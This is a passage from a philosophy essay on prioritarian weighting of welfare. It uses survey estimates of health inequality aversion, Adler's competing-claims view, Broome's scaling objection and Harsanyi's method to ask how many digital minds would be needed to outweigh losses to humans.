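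The median was 10.95. A respondent with this value would take four years from the richer group to give the poorer group an extra half-year. About 82% of respondents would give up some total health to reduce the inequality, and only 3% wanted to maximize total health regardless of who received it.

Robson, Harlass and Brück (2026), in *Health Inequality Aversion and Rank-Dependent Income Weights in the Netherlands*, used a similar design with 1,101 Dutch adults and based their main results on the 472 who passed comprehension and consistency checks. Their median was 5.36, which means a willingness to take four years from the better-off group to give the worse-off group one and a half. They also list medians from other countries, which range from 3.52 in Norway to 27.16 in Australia and include 12.12 in the USA and 13.9 in Japan, but warn that the studies also differ in method.

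A third design gives lower figures. Robson, O'Donnell and Van Ourti (2023), in *Aversion to Health Inequality*, had 337 people in the UK use sliders to divide resources among three imaginary individuals, some of whom got more health from each unit than others. The median participant had an ε of 3.17, but a single value fitted to all the participants' choices was 1.39. Individual estimates ranged from 0.73 at the tenth percentile to 104 at the ninetieth.

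The table shows what would follow if we used these estimates as values of γ.

| Estimate | γ | People at 100 whose unlimited gains count for less than one person's rise from 10 to 11 | Break-even number in the standard case |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK, fitted to all participants | 1.39 | None | 24 trillion |
| UK, median participant | 3.17 | 27 | 530 trillion |
| Netherlands, median | 5.36 | About 7,800 | 42,000 trillion |
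| England, median | 10.95 | About 5.5 billion | 7 × 10²¹ |

The Dutch and English medians would protect the humans against a quadrillion digital minds by a wide margin. But the respondents were comparing groups at 62 and 74, and the table applies their answers to people at 10 and 100. At the levels the respondents compared, the medians imply moderate weights, with a small health gain for the worse-off group counting 2.6 times as much as one for the better-off group in the Dutch study and about 7 times as much in the English one. With the same exponents, a gain at 10 counts about 229,000 times as much as a gain at 100 on the Dutch figure, and 89 billion times as much on the English one.

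The break-even number also depends on which family of functions we use to extrapolate. The English answers fit a Kolm–Pollak function with β = 0.15 per healthy year. If we treat a healthy year as one unit of welfare, a gain at 10 then counts under a million times as much as a gain at 100, and the break-even number is about 4 × 10¹⁷ instead of 7 × 10²¹. We can't infer the right function from the choices because, as Robson and colleagues point out, a researcher using this design has to assume one in advance. The Atkinson function fitted slightly better in the UK slider experiment, but that experiment covered a narrow range, so the result is weak evidence about a tenfold difference in welfare.

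When two groups are close together, even a large ε makes little practical difference. In Robson and colleagues' example of a bowel cancer screening programme, a reminder for everyone would produce 4,000 healthy years per 100,000 people, and a reminder aimed at the poorest would produce 3,850. Someone would need an ε of about 8 to prefer the second. So a high figure in these surveys needn't reflect an extreme attitude, and someone whose answer corresponds to ε = 8 might be horrified by what γ = 8 implies at 10 and 100.

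### Health, income and welfare

Even a perfect measurement of someone's aversion to unequal income wouldn't tell us her γ, because a utilitarian is averse to unequal income too. Suppose that welfare rises with the square root of income. An extra pound for someone with income y then adds welfare in proportion to y^(−1/2), and a prioritarian weights each unit of that welfare in proportion to y^(−γ/2). Multiplying the two gives

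ε = (1 + γ)/2.

A utilitarian would therefore have an ε of 0.5 for income, and someone with an ε of 1.5 would have a γ of only 2. If welfare rises with income in some other way, the same answers correspond to a different γ.

Healthy years are a better but still imperfect proxy for welfare. If later years add less to a life than earlier ones, a utilitarian has some reason to favour the group that dies younger. Respondents might also favour the poor because they are poor. The Dutch study suggests that this isn't the main explanation, since the median was 5.36 whether or not the groups had income labels.

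A more serious problem is that many respondents seem to care about the gap itself. In England, 27% were willing to accept smaller health gains for the worse-off group to reduce inequality. For example, they might choose two extra years for the poor and three for the rich over three for the poor and seven for the rich. No prioritarian could make that choice, whatever her γ, because it leaves both groups worse off. But the median still counts these people as extremely averse to inequality, so leaving them out would lower the median.

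Some of the respondents who always chose the more equal programme may not have understood the task. Among Dutch respondents whose answers could be classified, about 20% of those who failed the quality checks chose the more equal programme every time, compared with 5% of those who did best. The surveys show that most people give some priority to those with less health, but not that they give enough priority to lower levels of welfare to keep humans from being outweighed by trillions of digital minds.

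### Competing claims

Matthew Adler offers a theoretical argument for prioritarianism. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry presents it, anyone who would be better off in one outcome than in another has a claim to the first. If two people's claims conflict and nobody else gains or loses, the better outcome is the one the person with the stronger claim would favour. The strength of a claim may depend on how much the person would gain, how well off they are, or both.

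Suppose we can take 3 units from someone at 10 and give them to someone at 2. Both have 3 units at stake, so if their levels affect the strength of their claims at all, the person at 2 has the stronger claim and the transfer is an improvement. Adler also uses claims to defend separability. He thinks it is hard to explain why the strength of my claim against you should depend on someone the choice doesn't affect.

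The argument asks for very little, which makes it persuasive but also means that it can't tell us what γ should be. With γ = 0.01, a gain at 10 counts only 2% more than a gain at 100, yet the person at 2 still has the stronger claim. The same is true with γ = 100, and under leximin. Holtug's argument that a gain has more value the lower the level at which it falls has the same limitation, because it doesn't say how much more. (A utilitarian can also simply deny that levels matter. If the larger gain always wins in a conflict between two people, the resulting ranking has to be utilitarian.)

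Adler's framework suggests looking for an answer in conflicts between two people, since a complete set of judgements about them would determine the whole priority function. Without choosing a family of functions, we can work out some of the judgements someone must accept if she wants to protect the humans from a quadrillion digital minds, or 125,000 for each human. Suppose that 125,000 minds each rising from 100 to 100.1 can't outweigh one human's fall from 50 to 10. Then one person's rise from 100 to 12,600 can't outweigh it either. That person gains as much well-being as the 125,000 minds combined, and because the priority function never gets steeper, each further tenth of a unit adds no more priority-weighted value than the first.

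So anyone who wants this protection has to think that forty extra happy years for someone who would otherwise have ten matter at least as much as 12,500 extra years for someone who already has a hundred. I find this much easier to accept than the results for γ = 5, and someone could believe it without having thought about digital minds. For a quintillion (10¹⁸) digital minds, the 12,500 years become 12.5 million. But accepting such a comparison isn't enough to secure the protection, because a function could give the first tenth of a unit a lot of weight and later tenths almost none.

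### Whether concavity is just a way of measuring welfare

John Broome doubts that prioritarianism is distinct from utilitarianism. We could use −1/w as the measure of welfare itself, rather than as a priority function. Each human in the standard case would then lose 8,008 times as much as each digital mind gains, rather than 400 times. A utilitarian who adds up the new numbers ranks outcomes exactly as a prioritarian with γ = 2 does. Perhaps there is no real difference between giving the humans' losses extra weight and thinking that those losses are larger.

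The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry replies that the two scales differ on how large people's gains and losses are. We should choose a measure of welfare because it is plausible as a measure, not because it produces the moral ranking we want. Once we have such a measure, it makes sense to ask whether equal gains should get equal weight.

That seems right as a defence of prioritarianism in general. It helps less with digital minds, because we don't have an independent measure of wellbeing that covers them. Until we settle on one, "γ = 5" could describe very different amounts of priority. But changing the scale and the function together doesn't change the break-even number, so Broome's objection doesn't prevent swamping.

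A common way to give the numbers meaning is to tie them to risk. The entry calls this assumption Bernoulli and lists Broome, Hilary Greaves and David McCarthy among the many who adopt it. It implies that an even chance of 20 or 80 is exactly as good for somebody as 50 for certain. McCarthy defines prioritarianism by how it ranks lotteries.

On this assumption, strong concavity has a drawback. Suppose we can either toss a coin between Carlie and Dave, leaving the winner at welfare level 80 and the loser at 20, or give them both the same level for certain. With the coin toss, each can expect 50. A prioritarian who applies her function to the final outcomes thinks the certain option is better if it gives both more than 32 when γ = 2, or more than about 24 when γ = 5. With γ = 5, she would therefore choose an option that cuts each person's expected welfare by more than half.

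She could instead apply her function to each person's expected welfare. But then the coin toss is exactly as good as giving them both 50, even though its result is worse whichever way the coin lands. The entry shows that every view that favours transfers to the worse off faces this choice, and more expected welfare is at stake when γ is larger.

A prioritarian could also reject the Bernoulli assumption. Perhaps people can reasonably be cautious about their own lives and give a possible loss more weight than an equally likely gain of the same size. If the function describing this caution is the same as the priority function, the conflict disappears, and the utilitarian instead sometimes has to choose an option that gives everyone worse prospects.

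This would give us a reason for a particular γ that has nothing to do with protecting humans. But it would support strong concavity only if extreme caution were reasonable. With γ = 5, somebody at 50 should refuse any gamble with more than a 1 in 625 chance of leaving her at 10, however much she would otherwise gain. With γ = 10, the cut-off is about 1 in two million. With γ = 2, it is 1 in 5, which is still cautious, but I can imagine a sensible person choosing it.

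### Choosing γ to get the right verdict

Choosing a large γ because it protects humans can look ad hoc if no independent argument supports a large γ. A prioritarian can reply that we normally develop moral principles this way, by revising them when they have unacceptable results. Parfit appealed to Nagel's example of two children in the same way, and few would say that he should have chosen a function before considering any cases.

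I think this reply is correct, but it means she has to fit her other judgements too. If she uses an Atkinson function, agreeing with Nagel about moving to the city requires a γ of at least about 1.9. If she also thinks that large enough gains for one person at 100 should outweigh one unit for a person at 10, γ must be below about 2.03. A γ between these limits is well below what would protect the humans from a quadrillion digital minds. If she accepts that the one unit can outweigh unlimited gains for as many as a hundred people at 100, γ can rise to about 3.65, which raises the break-even number to about 1,300 trillion.

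She could look for a better function outside the Atkinson family, for example by adding a very shallow straight line, 0.000000001 × w, to the function for γ = 5. Large enough gains would then always outweigh small ones, and raising one person from 100 to a little over 8,000 would outweigh a rise from 10 to 11. This function gives more reasonable answers about humans than the original one. The break-even number in the standard case would still be about 1,800 trillion, so a quadrillion digital minds would not outweigh the humans.

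But this function is more open to the charge of being ad hoc. A slope ten times as large would reduce the break-even number to about 200 trillion, and her only basis for choosing a slope is the verdicts she wants. We might tolerate this if she were confident about those verdicts, but our judgements about a few people whose lives we can describe seem like better evidence than our judgement that a quadrillion small gains aren't enough. If we have to give one up, it should probably be the second.

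### Whether swamping is the right verdict

The judgement that digital minds shouldn't outweigh humans may be a mistake. Philosophers have had a similar dispute about Parfit's example of an enormous population whose lives are barely worth living. Stroppa cites Broome and Michael Huemer among those who discuss whether anyone can imagine numbers that large. If we can't, we may judge a quadrillion minds much as we would a few million, and we should expect to underestimate how much they gain in total.

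Stroppa cites Larry Temkin, Theron Pummer and Andreas Mogensen, among others, for the earlier reply that we can still grasp the claim that no number would be enough. This is a good reply for somebody who accepts leximin, but a prioritarian can't use it, because she thinks some number would be enough, whatever her γ. With γ = 5, she has to draw the line at about 20 quadrillion digital minds, and nobody has intuitions that precise about numbers that large.

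We can avoid the large numbers by considering one human at a time. For a prioritarian, a quadrillion digital minds against eight billion humans is the same as 125,000 against one. Suppose somebody loses forty happy years so that everyone in a city of 125,000, all of whom already have a hundred, can have another five weeks. We can understand every part of this example, and many people will still find it objectionable. So the objection to swamping can't rest entirely on our inability to imagine a quadrillion.

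But the smaller example can also make swamping look more reasonable. The economist John Harsanyi proposed evaluating an outcome as if we had an equal chance of being anyone in it. On this view, the policy offers an almost certain gain of five weeks in exchange for a 1 in 125,000 chance of losing forty years. Many of us would take that risk. Someone whose caution corresponds to γ = 2 would take it too, but someone with γ = 5 would accept only if the chance were below about 1 in 2.5 million.

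In the standard case, a prioritarian has a reason to reject Harsanyi's method. The humans know that they will lose, and they have no chance of being one of the digital minds. Their complaint is therefore more serious than that of a gambler who loses after taking a worthwhile risk, but this doesn't settle how many digital minds it should take to outweigh it.
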